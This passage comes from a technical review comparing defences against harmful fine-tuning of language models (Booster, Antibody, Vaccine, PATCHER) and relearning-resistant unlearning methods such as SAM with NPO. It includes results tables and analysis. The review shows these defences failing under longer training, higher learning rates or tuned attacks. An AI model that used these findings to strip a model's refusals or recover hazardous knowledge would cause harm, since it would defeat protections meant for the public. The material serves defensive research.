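| RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 39.1 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 |

Booster did best wherever the data contained harmful examples, and it did so without losing accuracy. It averaged 93.0 per cent on SST2, against 90.4 for plain refusal training. The advantage held on newer models, where Booster lowered the score at 10 per cent harmful data from 64.3 to 11.2 on Gemma2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 on Qwen2-7B. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma2-9B solved 13.4 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems after Booster and 13.8 per cent after plain refusal training.

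Results varied more between tasks. When news classification replaced film reviews, Booster scored 7.1 and plain refusal training 30.7. For GSM8K, an appendix gives 9.5 for Booster, 23.2 for plain refusal training and 10.0 for Lisa, which was six points less accurate than Booster. The main table gives 6.4 for Booster and 14.8 for plain refusal training on GSM8K, but the appendix lists that 14.8 under 5 per cent harmful data. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Booster scored 36.7 and plain refusal training 40.7, so most of the protection was lost. The AlpacaEval run made 100 passes over 700 examples, or 7,000 steps, so either the task or the longer training could explain the loss.

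### Why a large simulated step fails

Huang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1, and $\alpha$ with $\lambda$ fixed at 5. To first order, only the product $\lambda\alpha$ matters, so the table sorts their results by it.

| $\lambda$ | $\alpha$ | $\lambda\alpha$ | harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 31.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
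| 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 72.4 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 78.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 77.2 |

A penalty that is too strong fails, as the last row shows. Huang and colleagues think that it keeps the model from learning the refusals properly. But strength cannot explain the failure at $\alpha=0.5$, so the length of the step must itself do harm. A product of 2 gave a score of 5.2 with the short step, while a product of 2.5 gave 72.4 with the long one, far worse than no penalty. At a product of 5, the scores were 23.4 with the short step and 78.0 with the long one.

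A quadratic valley shows how this can happen. Let $h=\tfrac12ku^2$, where $u$ is the distance to the bottom and $k$ the curvature. The slope is $ku$, and a step of length $\alpha$ towards the bottom lowers $h$ by $k\alpha(u-\alpha/2)$. With $k=2$ and $u=0.2$, the true slope is 0.4. Dividing the drop by $\alpha$ gives an estimate of 0.39 for $\alpha=0.01$ and 0.30 for $\alpha=0.1$. At $\alpha=0.4$ the step crosses the valley and lands at the same height on the other side, so the estimate is zero. At $\alpha=0.5$ it is −0.1.

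When the estimate is negative, the penalty favours a model that is easier to attack. Doubling $k$ doubles the slope to 0.8 and makes an attack easier, but it also lowers the estimate from −0.1 to −0.2, so training would favour the steeper valley. The real harmful loss is far more complicated, but a step along its gradient can overshoot in the same way wherever the loss curves upwards strongly enough. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable optimisation and to a step too large to resemble real harmful training, which is consistent with this explanation.

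They also varied the number of harmful examples used during alignment. With 5, 10 and 20 examples, the harmful scores were 65.9, 61.0 and 54.0. The score fell to 5.1 with 50 examples and 2.3 with 100. More examples brought no further gain, and 5,000 gave 4.0. The main experiment had given 8.3 with the same number, so differences of a few points mean little here. With very few examples, the results are worse than those of plain refusal training. One possible reason is that a gradient is also zero at a minimum, so a model can satisfy the penalty on five harmful answers by memorising them, which offers little protection.

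The useful settings of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ also depend on the customer's task, which the company does not know when it aligns the model. Huang and colleagues list this as Booster's main limitation.

### Antibody

*Antibody* defends the model twice, once during alignment and again during the customer's fine-tuning. Its first stage defines the sharpness of the harmful loss as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta)=h(\theta)-\min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho}h(\phi),$$

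the largest drop that any weight perturbation of length at most $\rho$ can achieve. Divided by $\rho$, this is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of $h$ within that distance. In practice the method finds the minimum approximately with a single normalised gradient step, so the penalty is the same as Booster's, with $\rho=0.1$ in place of $\alpha$.

The difference is in the strength, which adjusts at every step. The method chooses the update closest to the alignment gradient that still reduces sharpness at a required rate. With the rate used in the experiments, the strength comes to

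$$\lambda_t=\max\left\{0,\;5-\frac{\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{sharp}}^\top\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{align}}}{\|\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{sharp}}\|^2}\right\}.$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, $\lambda_t$ equals Booster's default of 5. If refusal training would make the harmful loss steeper, the product in the numerator is negative and the penalty grows. If refusal training is already flattening the harmful loss, the penalty shrinks and can fall to zero.

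A second term in the alignment stage takes the same simulated harmful step and trains the model at the attacked weights to answer harmful prompts with a generic refusal. Its main purpose is to support the second stage, which weights the customer's examples. For each prompt $x$ with the customer's answer $y$ and a generic refusal $y_r$, the method computes

$$r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)},$$

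where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model assigns to an answer. An example's weight in its batch is proportional to $e^{r}$. If $r$ is 2 for a mathematics problem and −2 for a harmful request, the mathematics problem counts about 55 times as much. The aligned model thus helps to decide which examples it will learn from.

The paper adds the parts one at a time on Llama-2-7B, using 1,000 examples, 20 per cent of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K. The last row shows Booster's result in the same setting.

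| method | harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| plain refusal training | 23.9 | 10.9% |
| with the flatness penalty | 13.0 | 16.0% |
| and weighted fine-tuning | 4.4 | 13.8% |
| and the refusal term (full method) | 1.2 | 15.1% |
| Booster | 9.1 | 16.3% |

The flatness penalty alone did worse than Booster, even though they differ only in the penalty's strength. This is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the paper, in which the adaptive strength reportedly lowered Booster's harmful score consistently. The table gives no evidence that the alignment stage alone improves much on Booster. Adding the refusal term to Booster without weighted fine-tuning also had mixed results, lowering the score from 9.1 to 5.3 with 1,000 examples but raising it from 44.5 to 48.5 with 2,500.

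Most of *Antibody*'s lead over Booster depends on its second stage, which acts during fine-tuning. Across four tasks on Llama-2-7B, the average harmful score was 7.0 for *Antibody*, 19.0 for Booster and 33.6 for plain refusal training. But when Booster was combined with Lisa, which also acts during fine-tuning, the gap almost closed. On the three tasks used for this comparison, Booster with Lisa averaged 1.8 and *Antibody* 1.3, and on Gemma2-9B Booster with Lisa did better, at 2.7 against 4.7. A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can use either method, but someone who downloads the weights will leave the second stage out.

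The paper includes a measurement that most work on these penalties lacks. It compares the lengths of the gradients on individual harmful examples just before fine-tuning. These gradients are clearly shorter after the flatness penalty than after plain refusal training. With the penalty, they are also shorter than the gradients on harmless examples, whereas plain refusal training leaves them relatively long. The penalty therefore reduces the local Lipschitz constant of the harmful loss, on new examples as well as those used in training.

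*Antibody* also used separate datasets for alignment, attack and evaluation, correcting a flaw in earlier tests, where the datasets partly overlapped. Booster still beat plain refusal training by a wide margin, which suggests that the overlap did not produce its original results. However, Booster needed a good deal of alignment data. With 1,000 examples instead of 4,972, its average score over three tasks rose from 13.1 to 39.3, while the full two-stage method's rose only from 1.3 to 6.4. Alignment with Booster also took five times as long as plain refusal training, compared with three times in the earlier tests.

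### Vaccine and VaccineBooster

Vaccine, which Huang, Hu and Liu published earlier in 2024, disturbs activations instead of weights and uses no harmful answers. It rests on the idea that harmful fine-tuning breaks refusals by shifting the hidden embeddings, the vectors that pass between a model's layers. During alignment it looks for the worst such shift within a fixed size and trains the model to refuse in spite of it. If $a_l$ is the output of the attention module in layer $l$, the shift is

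$$\delta_l=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{a_l}\mathcal L_{\text{align}}}{\|\nabla_{a_l}\mathcal L_{\text{align}}\|}.$$

One pass through the network finds these directions, and a second computes the gradient with the shifts applied. To first order, the shifts raise the alignment loss by $\rho\sum_l\|\nabla_{a_l}\mathcal L_{\text{align}}\|$. Vaccine is therefore also a Lipschitz penalty, but on how strongly the alignment loss responds to changes in activations. This relates to weight changes indirectly, because changing one layer's weights shifts the inputs to the next layers.

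Vaccine's results have been less consistent than Booster's. It lowered the average harmful score from 33.6 to 28.2 over the range of harmful shares that Huang and colleagues tested. In the four-task comparison in *Antibody*, it did worse than plain refusal training, at 40.9 against 33.6. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that both Vaccine's shift and Booster's simulated step need careful tuning, and that a bad setting can make the defence fail or training unstable.

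Vaccine uses the alignment loss and activations, and Booster uses the harmful loss and weights, so they are easy to combine. Huang and colleagues tried this with only 500 alignment examples. Averaged over fine-tuning sets of 500 to 2,500 examples, the harmful score was 62.1 for Vaccine, 45.1 for Booster and 41.2 for both together. With 2,500 fine-tuning examples, the combination's harmful score was still 68.7, so combining the methods did not make up for the shortage of alignment data.

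Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) study the same combination in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, under the name VaccineBooster. Each step computes Booster's $g-g'$, restores the weights, computes the refusal gradient with Vaccine's shifts in place, and adds the two. This takes about four times the computation of plain training. They aligned Llama-2-7B for three passes over 5,000 examples, then attacked it with one pass over 500 harmful examples. Before the attack, every version refused all ten test prompts. The table shows the results after the attack. The moderation score comes from OpenAI's moderation service and runs from 0 to 1, where lower is safer.

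| method | moderation score | refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster only | 0.401 | 50% |
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 20% |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 0.329 | 40% |

Akram and colleagues suggest that Vaccine's part mainly makes the content safer while Booster's part preserves explicit refusals. Doubling the size of Vaccine's shift did lower the moderation score further, from 0.329 to 0.221, but changing $\lambda$ a thousandfold left the refusal rate between 30 and 40 per cent. They acknowledge that ten prompts can show little. The difference between 50 and 20 per cent is five refusals versus two, which is not statistically significant, and repeating the training with identical settings changed the rate by 20 percentage points.

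The Booster half has a more basic problem. The default $\lambda$ in these experiments was 0.001, with a simulated step of 0.1, while Huang and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 5 with the same step length, so the penalty is 5,000 times weaker. In the original tests, even $\lambda=0.1$ only reduced the harmful score to 25.6, from 31.8 without any penalty. The "Booster only" model may therefore be close to an undefended one, and there is no undefended model to compare it with. The experiment provides very little evidence about whether the two methods complement each other.

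### One simulated step and thousands of real ones

Booster and the first stage of *Antibody* each prepare the model for one harmful step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Akram and colleagues put rank-32 LoRA matrices on the query, key and value projections of Llama-2-7B, which adds about 25 million weights. A full-sized AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.00001 moves these weights by about 0.05, so the simulated step of 0.1 would be as long as two real ones. Two thousand real steps in a straight line would cover a thousand times the length of the simulated step, although in practice many of them partly cancel.

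The penalty constrains the slope of the harmful loss only at the starting weights, so how much it slows an attack depends on how the slope changes further out. If the slope stayed constant, cutting it to a tenth would make the attack take ten times as many steps. If it instead grew by 5 per cent at each step as the weights moved away from the flat region, the same cut would delay the attack by only 47 steps, because $1.05^{47}$ is about 10.

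The original experiments show that protection can extend well beyond one step. With 10 per cent harmful data, Booster's harmful score hardly rose over 2,000 steps, and the harmful loss fell slowly throughout. It didn't last when the dataset grew. At the same 10 per cent and 20 passes, Huang and colleagues found the following scores:

| fine-tuning examples | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
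| plain refusal training | 13.6 | 33.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| Booster | 3.8 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 33.6 | 50.9 |

The last column corresponds to 5,000 steps, with 250 different harmful examples. Booster at 2,000 examples reached about the same level as plain refusal training at 1,000, so in this setting it roughly doubled the amount of training needed to reach that level. The number of steps and the variety of harmful data increase together in this table, so their effects cannot be separated. *Antibody* comes closer to separating them by varying the number of passes over the same 1,000 examples. Booster's harmful score rose considerably between 10 and 100 passes, and rose quickly with the learning rate. The full two-stage method kept the score below 10 per cent at every number of passes, but began to fail at a learning rate of 0.0001.

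All these tests mix harmful examples with more harmless ones, which probably favours Booster. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. In a mixed dataset, that size depends mostly on the harmless examples, so a small harmful gradient has little influence. If every example is harmful, AdamW scales the small gradients up, and the weights move about as far as they would without the defence.

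In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences, including Booster and Vaccine, to four chat models and fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs the defended model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.37 on a 0-to-1 scale. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same part of training as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, 0.0001, all six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. At the same rate, the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-chat defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while the model's general capability improved.

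The one clear exception was VAA, a defence that perturbs weights and concentrates on the refusal examples the model handles worst. On Zephyr-7B, it kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, though the defended model was already much less capable than the undefended one before the attack. Each run used a single random seed. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to Booster, because four of the other defences had their settings tuned and Booster did not. Tuning would need to have a very large effect to change the result on Llama-3.1.

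An obvious remedy is to simulate more steps. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this with a method named PATCHER. It trains a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records the total weight change $\delta$. It then trains the original to refuse both at its own weights $\theta$ and at $\theta+\delta$, reusing the same $\delta$ for a number of updates to save computation. The paper compares the gradient used in such training with the true gradient of the refusal loss after a real attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. If the simulation has $T_{\text{train}}$ steps, no more than the real attack, the relative error is at most

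$$\eta\left[M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\right]$$

for a small learning rate $\eta$, up to terms in $\eta^2$. $M_-$ and $M_+$ bound the curvature of the harmful and the refusal loss, and $G$ bounds the ratio of their gradients along the part of the attack that the simulation leaves out. Simulating more steps shrinks the second term. The first remains even when the numbers match, because the method ignores how the attack's path depends on where it starts. The result is an upper bound for training that preserves refusals after an attack, so it applies to Booster's penalty on the harmful loss only by analogy.

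The experiments fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas Huang and colleagues had tested Booster only with LoRA. After plain refusal training and then an attack with harmful BeaverTails examples, the model complied with 56.0 per cent of the AdvBench prompts. The rate was 57.4 per cent with Booster, 72.6 per cent with Vaccine and 18.2 per cent with PATCHER. Across nine combinations of attack data and test prompts, Booster did slightly better than plain refusal training in three and worse in six.

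The longer simulation helped less against some datasets. When the attack used Toxic-DPO instead, PATCHER's figure on AdvBench was 71.4 per cent, compared with 76.1 for plain refusal training. TAR also simulates several harmful steps, but in the same BeaverTails test it ended at 91.2 per cent, far worse than Booster, which simulates only one.

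## Smoothness penalties in unlearning and how they fared in later tests

Unlearning trains a model to lose a body of knowledge, such as facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. A little fine-tuning on the same subject, called relearning, can bring the knowledge back, just as fine-tuning can undo refusal training. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with a simulated step much like Booster's. They compared it with four other ways of flattening the loss around the trained weights, and all five made relearning less effective. In a later test at several learning rates, the best of the five gave almost no benefit.

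### The forget loss

Unlearning uses a forget set, which contains the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set of unrelated text. Training minimises

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model predicts the forget set badly. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

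The main base method in these experiments is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. For a text $y$ from the forget set, let $r$ be the logarithm of its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one. NPO's loss for this text is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta r})$, where $\beta$ is a small constant, and its gradient is

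$$\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta r}}\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

The factor in front starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the text becomes less likely. For example, if $\beta=0.05$ and each token in a 500-token text has become 18 per cent less likely, $r$ is about −100 and the factor is 0.013.

This fading keeps NPO from damaging the model without limit, but it also makes flatness harder to interpret. The forget loss can be flat just because unlearning has gone far, even while the probability of the text still responds strongly to weight changes. Relearning normally uses the ordinary prediction loss, which has no such factor.

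### Five ways to smooth it

Fan and colleagues start from a contest between the developer and someone who wants the knowledge back:

$$\min_\theta\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\Bigr]+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

SAM solves this problem approximately, and here it is applied only to the forget loss. When NPO is used on a single text, SAM's uphill step points in the same direction as the first plain gradient step of relearning that text, because normalising the step removes the fading factor. Booster penalises how much a simulated step lowers the harmful loss, while SAM here minimises the forget loss at the attacked weights.

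The table gives all five methods, with $v=\nabla\ell_f/\|\nabla\ell_f\|$ for the uphill direction.

| method | replaces $\ell_f(\theta)$ with | quantity it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | $\ell_f(\theta+\rho v)$ | loss at roughly the worst weights within distance $\rho$ |
| random noise | $\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\,\ell_f(\theta+\delta)$ | average loss when every weight has noise of size $\sigma$ |
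| gradient-norm penalty | $\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert$ | loss plus its steepest slope |
| curvature penalty | $\ell_f(\theta)+\gamma\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta+\mu v)-\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert$ | loss plus the change in its gradient over an uphill step of length $\mu$ |
| weight averaging | no new loss; $\theta_{\text{avg}}\leftarrow\dfrac{n\,\theta_{\text{avg}}+\theta_t}{n+1}$ | none directly; the final model is an average over late training steps |

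Their differences show in a one-weight loss that equals $au+\tfrac12ku^2$ near $u=0$, with slope $a>0$ and curvature $k>0$. At $u=0$, SAM adds $a\rho+\tfrac12k\rho^2$ to the loss, random noise adds $\tfrac12k\sigma^2$, the gradient-norm penalty adds $a\rho$, and the curvature penalty adds $\gamma\mu k$. Random noise and the curvature penalty therefore don't penalize the slope.

The curvature penalty uses a finite difference: for a small $\mu$, the two gradients differ by about $\mu Hv$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the forget loss and $v$ is the unit vector along the gradient. The penalty does not divide by $\mu$, so its strength depends on the product $\gamma\mu$. It measures curvature only along the gradient, which can be far below the largest curvature. For example, if the curvatures along two axes are 100 and 1 and the gradient lies along the second axis, $\|Hv\|$ is 1.

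Minimising the curvature penalty also takes more computation than SAM. Write $d$ for the difference between the two gradients. If training treats $v$ as a constant, the gradient of the penalty is

$$\gamma\,\bigl(H(\theta+\mu v)-H(\theta)\bigr)\frac{d}{\|d\|},$$

which needs two Hessian-vector products, while SAM needs only one extra gradient. On a quadratic loss the two Hessians are equal and this expression is zero. The penalty can then do something only if training also differentiates through $v$, so that the gradient can turn towards flatter directions.

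The strengths of the five methods are hard to compare. To first order, SAM is a gradient-norm penalty of strength $\rho$, which Fan and colleagues set to 0.01. For the explicit gradient-norm penalty, they searched strengths between 1 and 10, at least a hundred times as large. For random noise, they searched sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. If this is the size of the noise on each weight, as the formula implies, even the smallest setting moves a model of 7 billion weights a total distance of about 84, more than 8,000 times SAM's step.

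A SAM step of length 0.01, spread evenly over 7 billion weights, changes each weight by only about 0.0000001, so anyone running a replication in bfloat16 would need to check that rounding doesn't erase the simulated step.

### Before and after relearning

Fan and colleagues ran their main experiment on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, using the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. After 125 steps of unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set, and also tried two and three passes over 20 examples. The results are averages over five random draws of those examples. The paper reports the share of wrong answers, but the table gives the share of right ones, so higher numbers mean more of the knowledge came back. The table's MMLU scores, from a broad test of general knowledge, were measured before relearning. Both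 tests have four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| method | MMLU | WMDP before | 20 examples | 40 | 60 | 20, two passes | 20, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 37% | 41% |
| random noise | 41% | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 54% | 58% |
| curvature penalty | 43% | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 41% | 48% |
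| gradient-norm penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 42% | 57% |
| weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 39% | 57% |

Every smoothed model recovered less than plain NPO in every column, and SAM always recovered the least or tied for the least. After one pass over 20 examples, SAM had regained 4 points and plain NPO 17. With 60 different examples the gap narrowed, as SAM regained 29 points and plain NPO 37. Three passes over 20 examples also show the model 60 examples in total, yet SAM then regained only 15 points. SAM therefore resisted repeated examples much better than different ones. This matters because someone who wants the knowledge back can usually find more than 20 relevant texts.

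Adding smoothing to NPO had little effect on general ability. SAM lowered the MMLU score by 2 points and random noise lowered it by 3, while weight averaging raised it by 2. NPO itself probably caused most of the loss, since RMU, an unlearning method that changes only three layers, left the score on the same test at 57 per cent.

SAM also helped GradDiff, a simpler method that raises the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. After relearning on 20 examples, SAM reduced WMDP accuracy from 55 to 35 per cent for GradDiff, but only from 61 to 58 per cent for RMU. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's smaller gain to the fact that it updates only three layers, while relearning can change all 32. Extending the simulated perturbation from those three layers to the first seven made RMU somewhat more robust.

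The length of the simulated step matters here too. In a test of how well a model had forgotten the Harry Potter books, the score for word-for-word recall after relearning was 67.5 with plain NPO, 70.9 with SAM at $\rho=0.001$, 58.4 at 0.01 and 53.0 at 0.1. Every version had a recall score of zero before relearning, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the largest step prevents effective forgetting. The largest step did damage the knowledge that the model was supposed to keep, lowering that score from 34.7 with plain NPO to 23.9.

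It is less clear that flatness caused the improvement. As evidence, Fan and colleagues plot the prediction loss on the forget set around each model, and the smoothed models do look flatter. But the plots use two random directions, which are weak evidence about the worst direction. The gradient norm of the relearning loss would be a more direct test, but the paper does not report it.

SAM may simply have unlearned more. The forget text is more likely at the perturbed weights, so NPO's fading factor is larger and training keeps lowering that likelihood after plain NPO has nearly stopped. WMDP accuracy before relearning can't be used to check this, because all the models already score at chance. The paper's results with adversarial prompts are consistent with this explanation: the SAM model's first few output tokens differed more from the original model's than plain NPO's did, and the prompts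 did not recover the knowledge. A fair control would be plain NPO trained for longer, until it lost as much general ability as the SAM model. Weight averaging also helped, without prolonging unlearning in this way, which is some evidence that flatness matters.

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models that describe images. Its version, SARE, applies SAM to a loss that suppresses mentions of objects absent from the picture. The paper compares SARE with EFUF, which uses the same data without SAM. The table gives the share of captions that mention an absent object.

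| model and method | before unlearning | after unlearning | after relearning on 140 examples | after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, EFUF | 49.4% | 41.8% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, SARE | 49.4% | 34.4% | 34.6% | 37.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, EFUF | 69.6% | 43.6% | 59.1% | 58.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, SARE | 69.6% | 37.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |

SARE kept most of its improvement on both models. It also started from a lower rate than EFUF, so the effects of stronger unlearning and greater stability are again hard to separate.

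### The same comparison at five learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested NPO with and without SAM in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, as part of a larger comparison with their own defence, SpecDef, which slows all further training. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B with AdamW at five learning rates and three random seeds, and counted the steps until the model answered more than 60 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Runs were also set to end if the model's perplexity doubled, a sign of collapse, but they mark no collapse for the models below.

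The table gives the average number of steps. Where the models had not reached the target after 510 steps, it gives their accuracy at that point in brackets.

| model | starting accuracy | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no unlearning | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RR | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
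| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 510 (49.9%) | 63 | 43 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 510 (45.6%) | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 40.8% | – | – | – | 510 (47.6%) | 126 |

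ELM and RR also suppress knowledge, and SimNPO is a simplified NPO. The last row shows a different kind of defence, a model that O'Brien and colleagues trained from the start on data without the hazardous material. That row has no results at the three lowest rates because the unfiltered version of the same model learned effectively only at rates of $10^{-5}$ and above.

SAM's advantage over plain NPO is 7, 0, 3 and 17 steps at the four higher rates. The standard deviations over the three seeds are 11 steps for both methods at $5\times10^{-6}$, and 11 with SAM against 25 without it at $3\times10^{-5}$. The averages are also consistent with accuracy being checked every ten steps. If so, the 7-step gap (73 against 66) amounts to two extra checks over three runs. Someone free to choose the rate would pick $10^{-5}$, the fastest for both models, and would need 43 steps with SAM instead of 40.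 A single run can also shift the averages elsewhere in the table. GradDiff's average of 223 steps has a standard deviation of 248, which almost certainly means that one of its three runs lasted the full 510 steps.

At the lowest learning rate, SAM did somewhat better, holding accuracy to 45.6 per cent after 510 steps, against 50.6 per cent for plain NPO. This result is closest to what Fan and colleagues found, but anyone trying to recover the knowledge can use a higher learning rate.

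### What differs between the two tests

Fan and colleagues used an older model, a small fixed set of examples and a fixed amount of relearning. They varied the number of examples and passes across runs but report no results at different learning rates. Rosati and colleagues trained until the model reached a target. Even the model without unlearning began below that target, at 48.2 per cent, so some of the training steps taught the model more than unlearning had removed.

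A short delay in relearning can look like a large advantage when the test stops early. Relearning in the first experiment took at most 60 steps, since it used at most 60 examples, counting repeats. In the second, plain NPO at $10^{-5}$ went from 28 to 62 per cent in 40 steps, about 0.8 points per step. At that pace, SAM's 8-point advantage after 60 different examples corresponds to a delay of about ten steps, which is within the range found in the sweep. The 22-point advantage after three passes over 20 examples is too large to explain this way. The models also differ, so SAM may have worked better on Zephyr.

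The learning rate matters partly because it sets the length of each step. Without warm-up, AdamW's first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate. If relearning trains all 8 billion weights, the total length of that step is about 0.09 at $10^{-6}$ and 2.7 at $3\times10^{-5}$, which is 9 and 270 times the radius of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues used in training. A single step at any rate in the sweep therefore probably goes well beyond the region SAM was designed to protect. Any protection after that depends on the flatness extending further than training required.

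How far the weights could move cannot be the whole explanation. RMU reached the target within 40 steps at $5\times10^{-6}$, which can move a weight by at most 0.0002, but not within 510 steps at $10^{-6}$, which can move one by up to 0.00051. Rounding is one possible reason. If the weights are in bfloat16, a change of 0.000001 registers only on weights smaller than about 0.0005, while a change of 0.000005 registers on weights up to about 0.002. Whatever the cause, a test at $10^{-6}$ alone would have made RMU look at least twelve times as resistant as a test at $5\times10^{-6}$.

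Rosati and colleagues also object to flatness as a defence on theoretical grounds. Plain gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature, so flattening the loss lets the attacker use a higher rate. If a penalty halves both the slope and the curvature, a step at the old rate lowers the loss by only about a quarter as much. Doubling the rate, which is now stable, brings the decrease to about half the original. The sweep shows no sign that SAM helped the attacker at high rates. At $3\times10^{-5}$ the SAM model was, if anything, slower, though the simple stability limit is only a rough guide here because AdamW rescales the gradient.

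### Measuring resistance

A fixed attack leaves too much to the person who designs the defence. *TamperBench* instead tunes the attack separately for each model. Let trial $i$ of an attack produce a model with harmfulness $s_i$ and general ability $u_i$, and let $u_0$ be the ability before the attack. The reported score is

$$\max_i\,\{\,s_i : u_i\ge 0.9\,u_0\,\}.$$

Hossain and colleagues explain that the limit on lost ability is necessary because, without it, the search on Qwen3-8B chose an attack that cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent. Such a model complies with harmful requests but is probably too damaged to give much useful help.

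The same reasoning applies to relearning. A hazardous-knowledge score near 25 per cent may mean that the defence held or that the attack broke the model. Rosati and colleagues check perplexity for this reason, but they count a broken model as a success for the defender. *TamperBench* discards attacks that break the model and looks for better ones, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

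The score excludes any loss of ability caused by the defence itself, because $u_0$ is the defended model's ability. Booster, the only defence in *TamperBench* that directly penalises sensitivity to weight changes, lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 14 percentage points at its default settings.

Booster gave little protection in return. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness after the malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hossain and colleagues then gave Booster a better chance:

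1. They weakened the LoRA attack to at most 64 steps, with 2 per cent harmful data, and tuned it against the undefended model.
2. They tuned Booster's settings to resist that fixed attack.
3. They tuned both the weak and the full attack again, this time against the defended model.

The tuned Booster cut harmfulness under the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Tuning also reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop in MMLU-Pro score from 14 points to 8. Under the full attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every case. Booster can therefore resist a small amount of harmful data on some models, which is roughly the situation it was designed for, but it gives almost no protection against more extensive training on such data. *TamperBench* studied only refusals, so it has no results for the smoothed unlearning methods.

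Both of these tests record a single number at the end of training or at a threshold. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, follow the model throughout the attack. They multiply safety, the share of WMDP biology questions answered wrongly, by capability, the average accuracy on three general tests, and add up the product over $T$ steps:

$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

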